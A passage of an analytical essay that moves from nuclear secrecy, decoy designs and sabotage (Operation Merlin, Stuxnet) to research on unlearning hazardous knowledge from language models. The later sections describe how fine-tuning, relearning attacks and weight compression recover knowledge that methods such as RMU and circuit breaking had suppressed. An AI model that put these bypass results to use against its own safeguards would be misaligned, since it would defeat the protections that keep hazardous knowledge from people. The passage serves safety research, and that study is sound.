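The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme after the war, mostly left outsiders alone when they speculated about secret matters. Early on it adopted a "no comment" policy, because telling people they had hit on classified information would itself reveal a secret. Officials sometimes appealed privately to an editor's patriotism instead. At times they applied the policy badly, giving a "no comment" on one paragraph but not another.

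The commission found it harder to ignore people who had worked on the bomb. In 1950 *Scientific American* planned four articles about the hydrogen bomb. Louis Ridenour, a physicist with no connection to weapons work, wrote the first, which was published without trouble. Bethe wrote the second, and 3,000 copies had been printed when the commission ordered the magazine not to publish it. According to *Scientific American*, a commission agent burned the copies on 20 March and supervised the melting of the printing plates. A member of the magazine's management had suggested burning the copies because someone might piece shredded ones back together.

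The commission then let the article appear with four cuts. Gerard Piel, the magazine's publisher, feared that someone might leak the affair to anti-communist politicians, so he took it to the *New York Times* himself. The newspaper reported the burning on its front page on 1 April.

The deleted passages were banal. One contained a basic point that Ridenour had made in print a month earlier. Wellerstein explains that the commission still had a reason to treat the two men differently. Ridenour's statement was one physicist's opinion, but a Soviet reader could have learned from Bethe's that American weapons scientists had found no easy short cut. Around the same time, according to Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950), the commission told its own scientists not to discuss even the unclassified technical aspects of the weapon. But burning the magazine drew far more attention to Bethe's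 article than the deleted passages could have.

In 2015 the Department of Energy asked Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, to remove about a tenth of his memoir. Ford published it uncut. Wellerstein, who had helped Ford with sources, saw nothing in the book that looked secret and expected the dispute to increase its sales.

Lists of forbidden subjects have the same weakness. While working at *Life* magazine during the war, Piel saw a telegram from government censors that named atomic energy and uranium among the topics to avoid. "I took that telegram as a reading list," he told an interviewer, as Scientific American reports. The Department of Energy removed the entire bibliography from the Nth Country reports it released, even though every publication in it was unclassified. It may have done so because the bibliography would have shown readers which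 few publications mattered. An AI developer that published an exact list of the documents it filtered out of its training data would be making a similar mistake.

Censors sometimes reveal the text they meant to hide by redacting it inconsistently. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that he once received two copies of the same secrecy guide from two reviewers who had blacked out slightly different passages. By combining the copies, he could sometimes read the whole guide, though most of it was dull.

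### Skill that documents leave out

Morland and the Livermore physicists recovered information that can be written down. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in the *American Journal of Sociology* that making nuclear weapons also depends on tacit knowledge. They add, in a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, that this knowledge may be impossible to put into words. People cannot steal it by photographing a document or preserve it in a library.

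Part of their evidence comes from the Manhattan Project. The physicists at first thought producing the nuclear material would be the hard part and turning it into a bomb would be simple. In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Teller not to join the bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many for engineering work the physicists had underestimated.

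MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers, who described relying on judgement that took years to acquire. Designers learned it from senior colleagues' criticism of their proposals and from comparing predictions with test explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, part of this knowledge would be lost. A later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb rather than just copy it. In this qualified sense, they argued, the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) applies the idea to policy, treating the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse.

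People often cite the Nth Country Experiment against this view, but Frank, who helped run it, held a similar one. He told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that most technical people would think passing on understanding is much harder and at least as important. Wellerstein makes a related point about the experiment's paper design. American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had calibrated their methods against many test explosions. The experiment's three newcomers, who worked from a library, had no comparable way to check their methods.

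The United States has since lost a skill of this kind by accident. A government plant made a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, until the 1980s, and officials needed more of it when they decided to refurbish the warheads in the 2000s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Restarting production delayed the first refurbished warhead by about a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. Los Alamos later explained that the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance the first workers had never recognised. Better records might not have helped, since the workers would not have known to mention the impurity.

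Fogbank is also evidence that lost knowledge can be recovered, because the agency relearned how to make it and came to understand the process better than the original makers had. New nuclear states have relearned much more, sometimes quickly. The United States took seven years to go from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union six, and China less than three. Kemp's history of centrifuge programmes also suggests that fairly small teams can pick up the necessary skills.

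The argument from speed is weaker for the atomic bomb itself. The Manhattan Project took about three years, less than the Soviet Union needed with a stolen design. Britain needed more than five after its government decided to go ahead in 1947, even with its Los Alamos veterans. France took eight years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. These countries had smaller economies than the United States and also had to find uranium and build reactors, so the dates cannot isolate the effect of missing skill. They do suggest that later countries had to repeat much of the work, even with documents and experienced people. MacKenzie and Spinardi are probably right that the need for tacit knowledge slows a new programme, but the record gives less reason to think that losing this knowledge would stop a determined state.

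Building a working device is far harder than working out the idea from public sources. Morland and the Livermore physicists each got an idea onto paper within about three years. Every country that has exploded a bomb also needed nuclear material, plants and a large skilled workforce. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a partial list of what a country needs, which contains hardly any documents but includes chemists, materials specialists, processing plants, a test site and institutions able to manage a large construction project.

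Keeping an idea secret helps most against someone who already has everything else needed to use it. Only a country that already had atomic bombs could have built a weapon from Morland's article. Wellerstein points out that if Morland could find the secret, such a country's own scientists probably could too.

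## Planted errors and cover stories in the nuclear record

Secrecy leaves a gap that outsiders can notice, as Flerov did with the missing physics papers. A government can instead fill the gap with false information and hope that nobody looks further.

The United States used a cover story when it tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. People saw the flash from more than 100 miles away, and the commander of a nearby air base announced that an ammunition store had exploded. The army aimed the story at local residents and reporters, who could not enter the test range to check it. The story held for three weeks, until the government abandoned it when announcing the bombing of Hiroshima. It could hardly have fooled the Soviet government, because Klaus Fuchs had told his Soviet courier in June that a test was coming.

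A false design is harder to sustain than a false story about an explosion, because engineers who build from the design eventually find out whether it works. The CIA tried to pass a false design to Iran.

### Operation Merlin

By January 1997 CIA officers were planning to give Iran a design for part of a nuclear weapon that would look genuine but never work. They settled on a firing set, the component that sets off the bomb. The reporter James Risen revealed the operation in his January 2006 book *State of War*. He had taken the story to the *New York Times* in 2003, but the paper dropped it after senior officials objected, according to the appeals court ruling *United States of America v. Jeffrey Alexander Sterling* (Traxler and Gregory, 2013). Most of the other public evidence comes from the 2015 trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer who had worked on the operation. A jury convicted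 him of leaking information about it to Risen, which he denies.

Prosecutors released many of the CIA's internal cables as trial exhibits, some of them in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2015). A Russian who had designed firing sets helped an American national laboratory copy a real Russian one, and by May 1997 the copy worked on a bench. The laboratory's staff then hid flaws in the plans, nested so that fixing one might cause another problem. They added a last flaw to stop the device from setting off a weapon even if the design seemed to work on paper. CIA officers wrote that they wanted to send the Iranians "down blind alleys", waste their money and discredit Russian technology. They also thought they had a good chance of learning whether Iran had adopted the design, because its parts list was so specific.

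Early in 1998 the laboratory tested the fake plans on a second team of its own firing-set specialists. It gave them the plans and a partial list of parts and asked them to make the device work, without telling them about the sabotage. The specialists took the plans for a genuine Russian design and never suspected sabotage, but after three months of intense effort they had fixed enough flaws to get a version running on a bench. According to Courthouse News, the engineer who led the laboratory's work, identified at the trial as Walter C., testified that the team had found only about 25% of the flaws.

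This test is the best public evidence on how well the fake could have worked, and it is not very reassuring. Engineers expect plans to contain mistakes and correct them as they go, so they can repair a sabotaged design without realising it was sabotaged. CIA officers were more optimistic. They argued that success on the bench would give the Iranians false confidence, and that the remaining flaws would appear when they tried to fit the device into a weapon. The Iranians would then spend more and more, and probably blame their own inexperience. That may be right, but the specialists never tested this part of the argument because they ran out of time to try building the device into a weapon-style casing.

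A second Russian, an engineer code-named Merlin who had worked at a Soviet nuclear weapons site, was to deliver the plans. He spent more than a year writing to Iranian institutions but got few replies. In early 2000 he went to Vienna to find Iran's mission to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. The Associated Press article *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial* reports that he had trouble finding the building and that nobody answered the door. He left the envelope in a mailbox and covered it with a newspaper.

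The CIA had deliberately left parts out of the plans so that Iran would have to contact Merlin and pay for the rest. He was supposed to leave an American address, but he thought it would look suspicious and left an email address instead, to which the Iranians never wrote. Merlin testified that he and senior CIA officers still considered the mission a success. Officers had set a standard that was much easier to meet than deceiving Iran. In a December 1998 cable, they said they would be satisfied if an Iranian official merely accepted the plans and sent them home for study.

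### Where Risen and the trial witnesses disagree

Risen wrote that Merlin noticed the defects and tipped off the Iranians, according to The Irish Times' *US agency accused of Iran gaffes on nuclear weapons*. Iran could then have ignored the flaws, used the sound parts of the plans and sped up its programme. Dawn's *Book reveals botched plot* (2006) reports Risen's claim that the errors were so rudimentary that good Russian scientists could easily have fixed them. The CIA responded that every chapter of Risen's book contained serious inaccuracies. Risen still called the operation botched in The Intercept's *The Biggest Secret* (2018).

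According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, prosecutors said at the trial that nobody had found the flaws and that the CIA had told Merlin the plans were "incomplete", not "flawed". The CIA officer who oversaw the operation, identified as Bob S., testified that Merlin's first reaction to the plans was "This won't work." Bob S. said Merlin had noticed only the parts that the designers had deliberately left out. The cables from 1998 support this, since they record Merlin asking why some items on the parts list were not in the drawing.

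But one of those cables also mentions unspecified "other minor details" that Merlin and the firing-set designer had noticed or questioned. Marcy Wheeler, who covered the trial, points out in *Merlin*, a post on her blog emptywheel, that Walter C. left the designer's questions out of his testimony. Merlin clearly saw that something was wrong with the plans, but outsiders cannot tell whether he saw any of the hidden flaws or only the gaps that the CIA wanted the Iranians to see.

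Merlin denied having second thoughts about the mission and called parts of Risen's book completely untrue. But he had reasons to say so, because the CIA had paid him $66,000 in 2000 and he was unlikely to want to admit to sabotaging its operation. He seems to have improvised the letter he left with the plans, so emptywheel (2015) argues that his own account is the only evidence of what he told the Iranians.

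The witnesses were more confident that the plans could not have helped Iran. Walter C. said the team's guiding principle was "Do no harm." Laboratory experts had told the CIA that the design was at least twenty years too advanced for a beginner and would not work on a simple first bomb, even without the sabotage. Walter C. added that Iran's scientists had far less experience than the Americans who found a quarter of the flaws.

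Wheeler sees a contradiction in this, because the CIA had also planned for the possibility that Russian scientists were helping Iran. If they were, Iran's own inexperience offered less protection. According to the document approving the export, there was still a "very remote possibility" that someone with the missing specifications and the right manufacturing technology could build a working device.

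The trial evidence weakens Risen's claim that the flaws were obvious, since a team of specialists missed most of them. A good engineer might still have learned something from the plans, but there is no public evidence that any Iranian engineer did.

Nobody outside the two governments knows whether anyone in the Iranian mission opened the envelope, or whether a weapons designer ever saw the plans. No reply came, as one would expect whether the Iranians threw the plans away, recognised a trap, or spent years trying to build the device. Bob S. testified that three to five years of study would not have been inconceivable. Before the trial, Sterling's lawyers asked for American intelligence on Iran's nuclear weapons capabilities since 1997, which might have helped settle the matter. Prosecutors opposed the request (U.S. Department of Justice, 2011).

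The CIA had enough confidence in the method to use it again. Wheeler reports that Merlin approached other countries between 2001 and 2003, and that in March 2003 the agency was trying to reach Iran through him again. Bob S. said the publication of Risen's book "shut it down completely", and no target is publicly known to have exposed the operation before it was leaked.

### Sabotaged parts and red mercury

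A former CIA official, who did not want to be named, told reporters in 2006 that the United States had also tampered with equipment. According to The Irish Times, the official said the United States had several times found Iran buying equipment for nuclear weapons and, instead of stopping the sale, "fiddled with the equipment", especially computers, before it reached Iran. The official gave no dates and did not say whether the tampering worked.

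In 2007 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that someone had tampered with power supplies Iran had imported through Turkey, and that the power supplies had wrecked about 50 centrifuges. The deception ended as soon as the centrifuges broke. He said his staff now checked imported equipment before using it.

The computer virus Stuxnet lasted longer, going undetected for at least a year. The United States and Israel reportedly built it to damage centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, though neither has acknowledged doing so. It interfered with the machines while showing the operators recordings of normal readings, so the engineers could not see the fault on their screens. In June 2010 a security company in Belarus found it while investigating a customer's malfunctioning computers in Iran.

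People have believed in red mercury for far longer, although probably no weapons laboratory ever has. In the late 1980s Soviet and Western media began reporting that it was very important for nuclear bombs, without explaining what it was. Would-be buyers soon appeared on the black market, and con artists described the substance as whatever each buyer hoped for. Every sample that scientists have publicly analysed was something ordinary and useless for weapons. Yet in 2009 people in Saudi Arabia were paying enormous sums for old sewing machines because of a rumour that the machines contained red mercury.

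Official secrecy helped the hoax survive. The people who could best explain why no such substance belongs in a bomb were not allowed to describe everything that goes into one. A smuggler who suspected a fake could not easily take it to a reputable laboratory or complain to the police. No single discovery ended the hoax, because new buyers kept arriving who had not heard of the earlier tests or did not believe them.

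### When a fake works

These cases are a small and biased sample. The public usually learns of a deception because someone leaks it, the target finds it or the deceiver no longer needs it. A deception that is still working may remain secret, so nobody can use the public cases to estimate how often deception succeeds. The people who describe these cases also have something at stake. The CIA's witnesses were defending their own work, and prosecutors said Sterling had leaked out of spite.

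The cases are more useful for working out what a fake needs. Suppose a government acquires a weapon design and believes there is a probability $f$ that it is fake. Building from a fake would waste an amount $L$, and a reliable check costs $c$. The check is worth paying for if

$$c < f \times L$$

If $10 million is at stake and the government thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance of a fake, it should be willing to spend up to $500,000 on a check, or up to $5 million if it thinks the chance is one in two. A fake is therefore most likely to work when checking is expensive and the target suspects little.

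The firing-set plans were hard to check, since specialists needed months to repair even some of the flaws. The red mercury hoax worked mainly on people without a decent laboratory, because anyone with one could easily test a sample.

A target with a second source can check information with much less work by comparing the two. Soviet physicists compared Fuchs's data with their own results, so a planted error would have had to go unnoticed in that comparison. The Iranians targeted by Merlin may also have had other sources, such as A.Q. Khan's network or Russian scientists, and the CIA could not be sure what those sources had told them.

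Small mistakes can raise suspicion even if the technical content is good. The plans Merlin delivered were supposed to be Russian, but the parts list was in English. Walter C. admitted under cross-examination that he had never seen a Russian design with an English parts list.

Targets also skip easy checks when a fake agrees with what they already believe. From 2001, Western intelligence agencies received forged documents, or reports based on them, about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. This material helped persuade American officials that Iraq was seeking a bomb. The IAEA obtained copies in February 2003 and showed within weeks that the documents were forged, partly by checking names and dates against public information.

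To convince an expert, a fake has to contain a lot that is true, and the expert can learn from the true parts. The CIA's fake began as a working copy of a real Russian design, and its parts list identified the essential components. The CIA limited what it gave away by leaving out two of the hardest parts. But the more a deceiver leaves out, the less reason the target has to spend years on the design. Anyone who writes decoy data for an AI model faces a similar choice between making it convincing and withholding useful information.

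Discovering a fake also puts the target on guard. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2015), prosecutors argued that after Risen's book, America's adversaries knew what kind of operation the United States could run and might take countermeasures. An exposed fake can also reveal which part of the problem the deceiver thinks is important, as clumsy censorship can.

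Finding a fake can also hurt the target government, which may then start to doubt genuine documents. A government may doubt them even before it finds a fake, as Beria did when he suspected a trap in the genuine British report of 1941.

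## Removing knowledge from a model that is already trained

An AI developer can try to remove knowledge from a trained model, a process called unlearning, because it holds all the weights and can change any of them. Unlearning is the cheapest method to try first, since the developer works on a finished model and doesn't pay for a new pretraining run. It also needs few labelled examples. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) puts these at less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to check all of it.

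### How unlearning works

The developer first collects two sets of text. The forget set covers the subject to remove, and the retain set is a sample of what the model should keep. For hollandaise, the forget set might hold a few hundred recipes for the sauce, and the retain set other recipes and ordinary web pages. A training program then repeats a short cycle:

1. It feeds the model some text from the forget set and measures how far the model's response is from the one the developer wants, such as nonsense.
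2. It feeds the model some text from the retain set and measures how far the response has drifted from what it was before.
3. It adds the two measurements and adjusts the weights slightly to make the total smaller.

The developer also chooses how much weight to give the second measurement. With too little weight, the training removes the model's knowledge of how to cook, and with too much, it fails to remove the recipe.

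The retain set protects only the knowledge it represents. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that models store different pieces of knowledge in overlapping parts of their weights, so removing one can damage another that seems unrelated. The damaged model often still answers fluently but wrongly. A developer who checks only whether the requested knowledge is gone will not notice the damage.

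### The methods of 2024 and the hopes for them

The researchers who published the WMDP benchmark in 2024 published an unlearning method with it, called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers, which the next layers use to work out what comes next. RMU scrambles these numbers for text in the forget domain. It picks a random direction at the start and trains the model so that, at a chosen layer, all forget-domain text produces numbers pointing that way. Everything else should produce the same numbers as before. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

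$$L = \lVert h(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the model's current internal response to a piece of text, and $h_0$ is its response before unlearning. The random direction is $u$, and $c$ sets how far to push the response in that direction. The weight given to the retain set is $\alpha$. The first term is small when every page about hollandaise produces the same meaningless numbers, which give the later layers no useful information.

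Circuit breaking, also from 2024, works on the same principle but targets harmful answers in general. It trains the model so that its internal response to harmful text points at right angles to the original response, while again keeping its response to harmless text the same. The method is named after the electrical circuit breaker because it is meant to interrupt the model partway through a harmful answer.

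These methods appealed to people who had watched users talk models out of their refusals, because if the knowledge was gone, no prompt could bring it out. Filtering seemed unrealistic at the time. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, called it impractical to filter such large datasets and repeat pretraining. RMU also did well in early tests, lowering scores on hazardous questions and withstanding many automated attempts to trick the model, although people writing their own prompts still got through.

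### Asking about the facts that nobody gave back

Deeb and Roger wanted to know whether such methods remove knowledge or hide it, and they began with a strict definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a world in which it was founded in 1949, and a model trained there. If unlearning has really removed the date, nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from. In symbols,

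$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the true answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Nobody can calculate it directly for a model with billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger devised a test that approximates it.

Researchers collected facts that a model knew, such as the years of separate historical events, choosing them so that knowing some would not help in guessing the others. They applied unlearning to all of the facts, then fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of them and asked it about the remaining fifth.

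This training contained no information about the last fifth of the facts, so any of those the model could recall again must have been in its weights all along. The fine-tuning had only undone a general suppression of this kind of fact. Simpler relearning tests use the same material for retraining and testing, so a good score might show only that the model has learned it again.

Deeb and Roger tested three methods on the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights: reversing ordinary training on the forget set, a simple form of overwriting with wrong answers, and RMU. They kept only unlearned models that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other subjects. Every method failed on knowledge from pretraining, including a cleaned-up version of WMDP. After the fine-tuning, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model, which had received the same fine-tuning.

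That figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 65% on questions with four options and the unlearned model recovers to 57%, which is 88% of the original accuracy. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the model has regained 32 of the 40 points that reflect knowledge, or 80%.

Two checks support the reasoning. In the first, Deeb and Roger made up random birthdays for invented people, then took a model that had never seen them and fine-tuned it on four-fifths of the list. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above guessing, so learning some of the birthdays did not reveal the others. In the second, they put birthdays in one half of a model's layers and allowed unlearning to change only the other half, so the birthdays had to still be there. Accuracy was 35% after unlearning and returned to 83% after the test.

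Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem either. The historical dates still came back when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain questions to 25%. So the need to protect other knowledge cannot be the only reason these methods fail.

Unlearning worked better on the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. For two of the three methods, the test recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They had only one such dataset, but the result is a reason to distrust studies that teach a model made-up facts and then remove them, because a model normally learns hazardous knowledge in pretraining, where unlearning worked badly.

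A method that hid each fact separately, in its own part of the model, might pass the test without removing anything. The test also requires facts that are independent of one another, so it is of little use for skills. Learning one part of programming helps with learning the others, however the subject is divided, and the same is probably true of much laboratory know-how.

### What has changed since

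By 2026 researchers had proposed many methods meant to survive further training. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues compared ten earlier defences, mostly on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. None withstood ordinary fine-tuning once the researchers varied the training settings. The comparison included RMU and a method labelled RR, which is probably circuit breaking, whose inventors called their procedure representation rerouting. The unlearned models scored between about 20% and 34% on WMDP-Bio at first, and more than 60% after brief further training.

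Some of that rise was new learning, since the unmodified Llama model also rose, from 48% to above 60%. The comparison therefore does not show how much knowledge unlearning had left behind. Still, unlearning gave little protection against someone who has the weights and suitable material, which is the case that matters for an open-weight model.

Rosati and colleagues also proposed a defence that rearranges the weights so that the model behaves as before but breaks down when someone tries to fine-tune it. It held against the standard fine-tuning they tried, on models of up to 20 billion weights. They then proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo this and a broad class of similar defences, with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size. They recommend it for preventing accidental misuse and hardening safeguards, but not for stopping a determined attacker. It also blocks harmless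 fine-tuning, one of the main reasons people want open weights.

A model may resist relearning the removed knowledge only because it has become worse at learning anything. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that models which relearn equally little can differ considerably in how well they learn new tasks. Anyone who claims that an unlearned model resists relearning should therefore also show that it can still learn something harmless.

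Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why unlearning is so fragile. A model's internal responses vary mostly along a few main directions, which many different texts share. Ordinary unlearning changes the model mainly along these directions, and relearning reverses those changes, often by more than 90%. Changes along the many minor directions, which carry the detail of individual texts, last longer. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly concludes that durability depends on which weights unlearning changes rather than on how far it moves them in total.

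Xiao and colleagues developed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which changes the model along the minor directions. They used the Deeb and Roger test on MCU combined with two other recent techniques, MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking turns the output of certain layers away from its original direction, much as circuit breaking does. CIR removes the shared directions from each training step. The results below are for WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores about 25%. MMLU is a broad exam in school and university subjects.

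| Method | MMLU | Removed facts, after unlearning | Removed facts, after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The result in the last row is much better than any Deeb and Roger saw. Accuracy on the removed facts stays near chance and the model keeps its general knowledge, whereas RMU lowered its MMLU score by almost 20 points. Most of the improvement came from CIR, which Sondej and Yang had proposed in 2025. Adding MCU to RMU alone lowered the recovered score by only about one point.

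MCU deliberately changes the directions that carry the detail of individual texts, so it may hide facts one at a time instead of removing them. The Deeb and Roger test may miss facts hidden this way. Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack designed with their method in mind, but they leave trick prompts and compression to future work.

Most people who run a large model first compress it by storing each weight less precisely. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains how this can unintentionally reverse unlearning. Unlearning spreads tiny changes over billions of weights. In the paper's experiments, the typical change was 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between neighbouring values in a common compressed format, so rounding erased the change to most weights. The paper cites earlier work in which compression recovered up to 83% of the removed knowledge, but its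 own tests found a smaller effect, of several percentage points.

Sadhu and colleagues respond with a method that makes larger changes to about 3% of the weights. Compressing their unlearned model lowered its score on the removed subject by four points, so compression now helped the unlearning. They designed the method to withstand rounding, which is a separate and easier requirement than withstanding deliberate fine-tuning.

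Other recent work is less encouraging. *BLADE* (2026) introduces an unlearning method of the same name and reports that retraining the model on the removed material weakens the method's effect. The test used small models, with 1 and 3 billion weights, and facts about invented authors. Two years after RMU raised hopes, *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) warns that a low score straight after unlearning may mean the knowledge is only suppressed.

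### Training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one

Lee and colleagues began with an experiment that helps explain why a model's good behaviour is poor evidence that knowledge has been removed from it. They trained one small model, with 100 million weights, on English and Korean text, and a second on English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model until its output was almost indistinguishable from the English-only model's on both English and Korean text.

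The bilingual model answered as if it had never learned Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the model that had never known it. They found the same with arithmetic, using a model meant to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Two models can therefore answer every test question identically and still differ in what their weights hold.

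The researchers also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only one. This model had no earlier knowledge of Korean to recover, and it learned the language about as slowly as the model it copied.

This suggested a repair. The developer first makes the model unlearn the subject in the ordinary, shallow way, then uses it as the teacher for a fresh model, the student, which learns to reproduce its predictions. This process is called distillation. If the teacher responds to every page about hollandaise with noise, the student copies the noise, and nothing in the teacher's output conveys the recipe still stored in the teacher's weights. In the language and arithmetic experiments, students resisted relearning far better than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

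The student can only be as good as the teacher's behaviour. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU produced a poor teacher because it damaged addition and subtraction, and the model still showed a little ability to multiply and divide. Training the teacher to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set worked better.

Training a student from scratch gives up the main attraction of unlearning, which is that it takes little computation. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a compromise called UNDO. They blended the unlearned model's weights with random noise, then trained this damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. Adding more noise made the unlearning more durable, but repairing the copy then took more computation. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation that retraining would have taken.

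The results were weaker on a realistic task. The researchers applied UNDO to Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights, and tested it on WMDP. The model relearned the hazardous knowledge more slowly than after ordinary unlearning, but its MMLU score fell by almost 5% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They think the imitation stage was too short, since it used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. That is plausible, but testing it would require a longer run. The companies best placed to do one already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so adding an unlearning step beforehand would cost them little.

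### Confining the knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Another fix is to prepare for removal during pretraining, using a method called gradient routing that Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. The developer sets aside a small part of the model for the hazardous subject, controls which weights each piece of text can change, and deletes that part after training. The developer can't start with a finished model, but knows where the hazardous knowledge is.

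Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text with a hazardous label changes only the reserved part.
- While the model trains on text with a safe label, the reserved part is switched off, so that the rest learns to manage without it.
- Text without a clear label changes the whole model.

Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, a topic that made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology.

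To measure durability, they retrained several models on biology until each predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did. A model treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology text, while their own model needed 92 million. A model trained without biology needed 85 million, and one trained without biology and its neighbouring subjects needed 92 million. Their method slowed general learning by about 5 or 6%. Some of its durability may come from the resulting slight loss of quality, because in the later stages of retraining their model did no better than a filtered model of equal general ability.

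The method's most useful property is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on under a million tokens of Spanish. Once the labelled Spanish text has shaped the reserved part, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes that part too. Cloud and colleagues had predicted this effect and called it absorption. Filtering doesn't have this tolerance, because the model keeps what it learns from any text the filter misses.

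*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once and to models of up to 5 billion weights. Its method, GRAM, gives each subject its own removable module. In the most realistic experiment, the researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

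Each model's score on a subject is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to do equally well on that subject. A score of 0.6 means that the model predicts text on the subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. The score is unlikely to reach zero after removal, because a model that knows English will predict any English text fairly well.

In a simpler test on children's stories with a much smaller model, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it kept and 0.77 on the ones it removed. Separately trained filtered models scored 0.96 and 0.78. A short round of fine-tuning on the removed topics raised GRAM's score on those topics to 0.86 and the filtered models' score to 0.87. With an ordinary unlearning method, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost a complete recovery. The 800-million-weight models showed the same pattern.

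When the researchers hid the labels of half the data, GRAM did much better than filtering. It scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, where lower is better, and the filtered models scored 0.85. Filtering did as well as GRAM when every label was correct, so GRAM's advantage depends on how bad a developer's labels are. They are probably quite bad at the scale of a real pretraining run.

Deletable modules also let a developer serve different users from one model. A vaccine laboratory could get a version with virology switched on while the public gets one without it. Four modules give 16 combinations, and in Roland and colleagues' tests, switching on several at once did no harm. Filtering would need a separate model for every combination, and it took five times as much computation as GRAM for the five versions they compared. For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the module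 before publishing, because anyone who has the module can switch it on. A company that keeps a full version for trusted users therefore has to guard it against theft.

Roland and colleagues found that the removed subjects became harder to recover as models grew, but their evidence is limited. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and their largest, with 5 billion weights, is far smaller than leading models. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether anyone could misuse them. Their fine-tuning attack used about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect a larger attack to recover more of the removed knowledge. They also do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

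In October 2026, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* applied gradient routing to models with 8 and 32 billion weights. But the goal was to remove unwanted behaviour, and the removable parts were added after pretraining. It is not yet known whether a developer can use gradient routing to confine hazardous knowledge in a model of that size.

Modules do not solve the dual-use problem either. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate hazardous knowledge cleanly from useful knowledge where the two overlap heavily.

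Ordinary unlearning can stop a model from revealing hazardous knowledge, but the knowledge remains in the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can recover it.

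## Filtering the training data of language models

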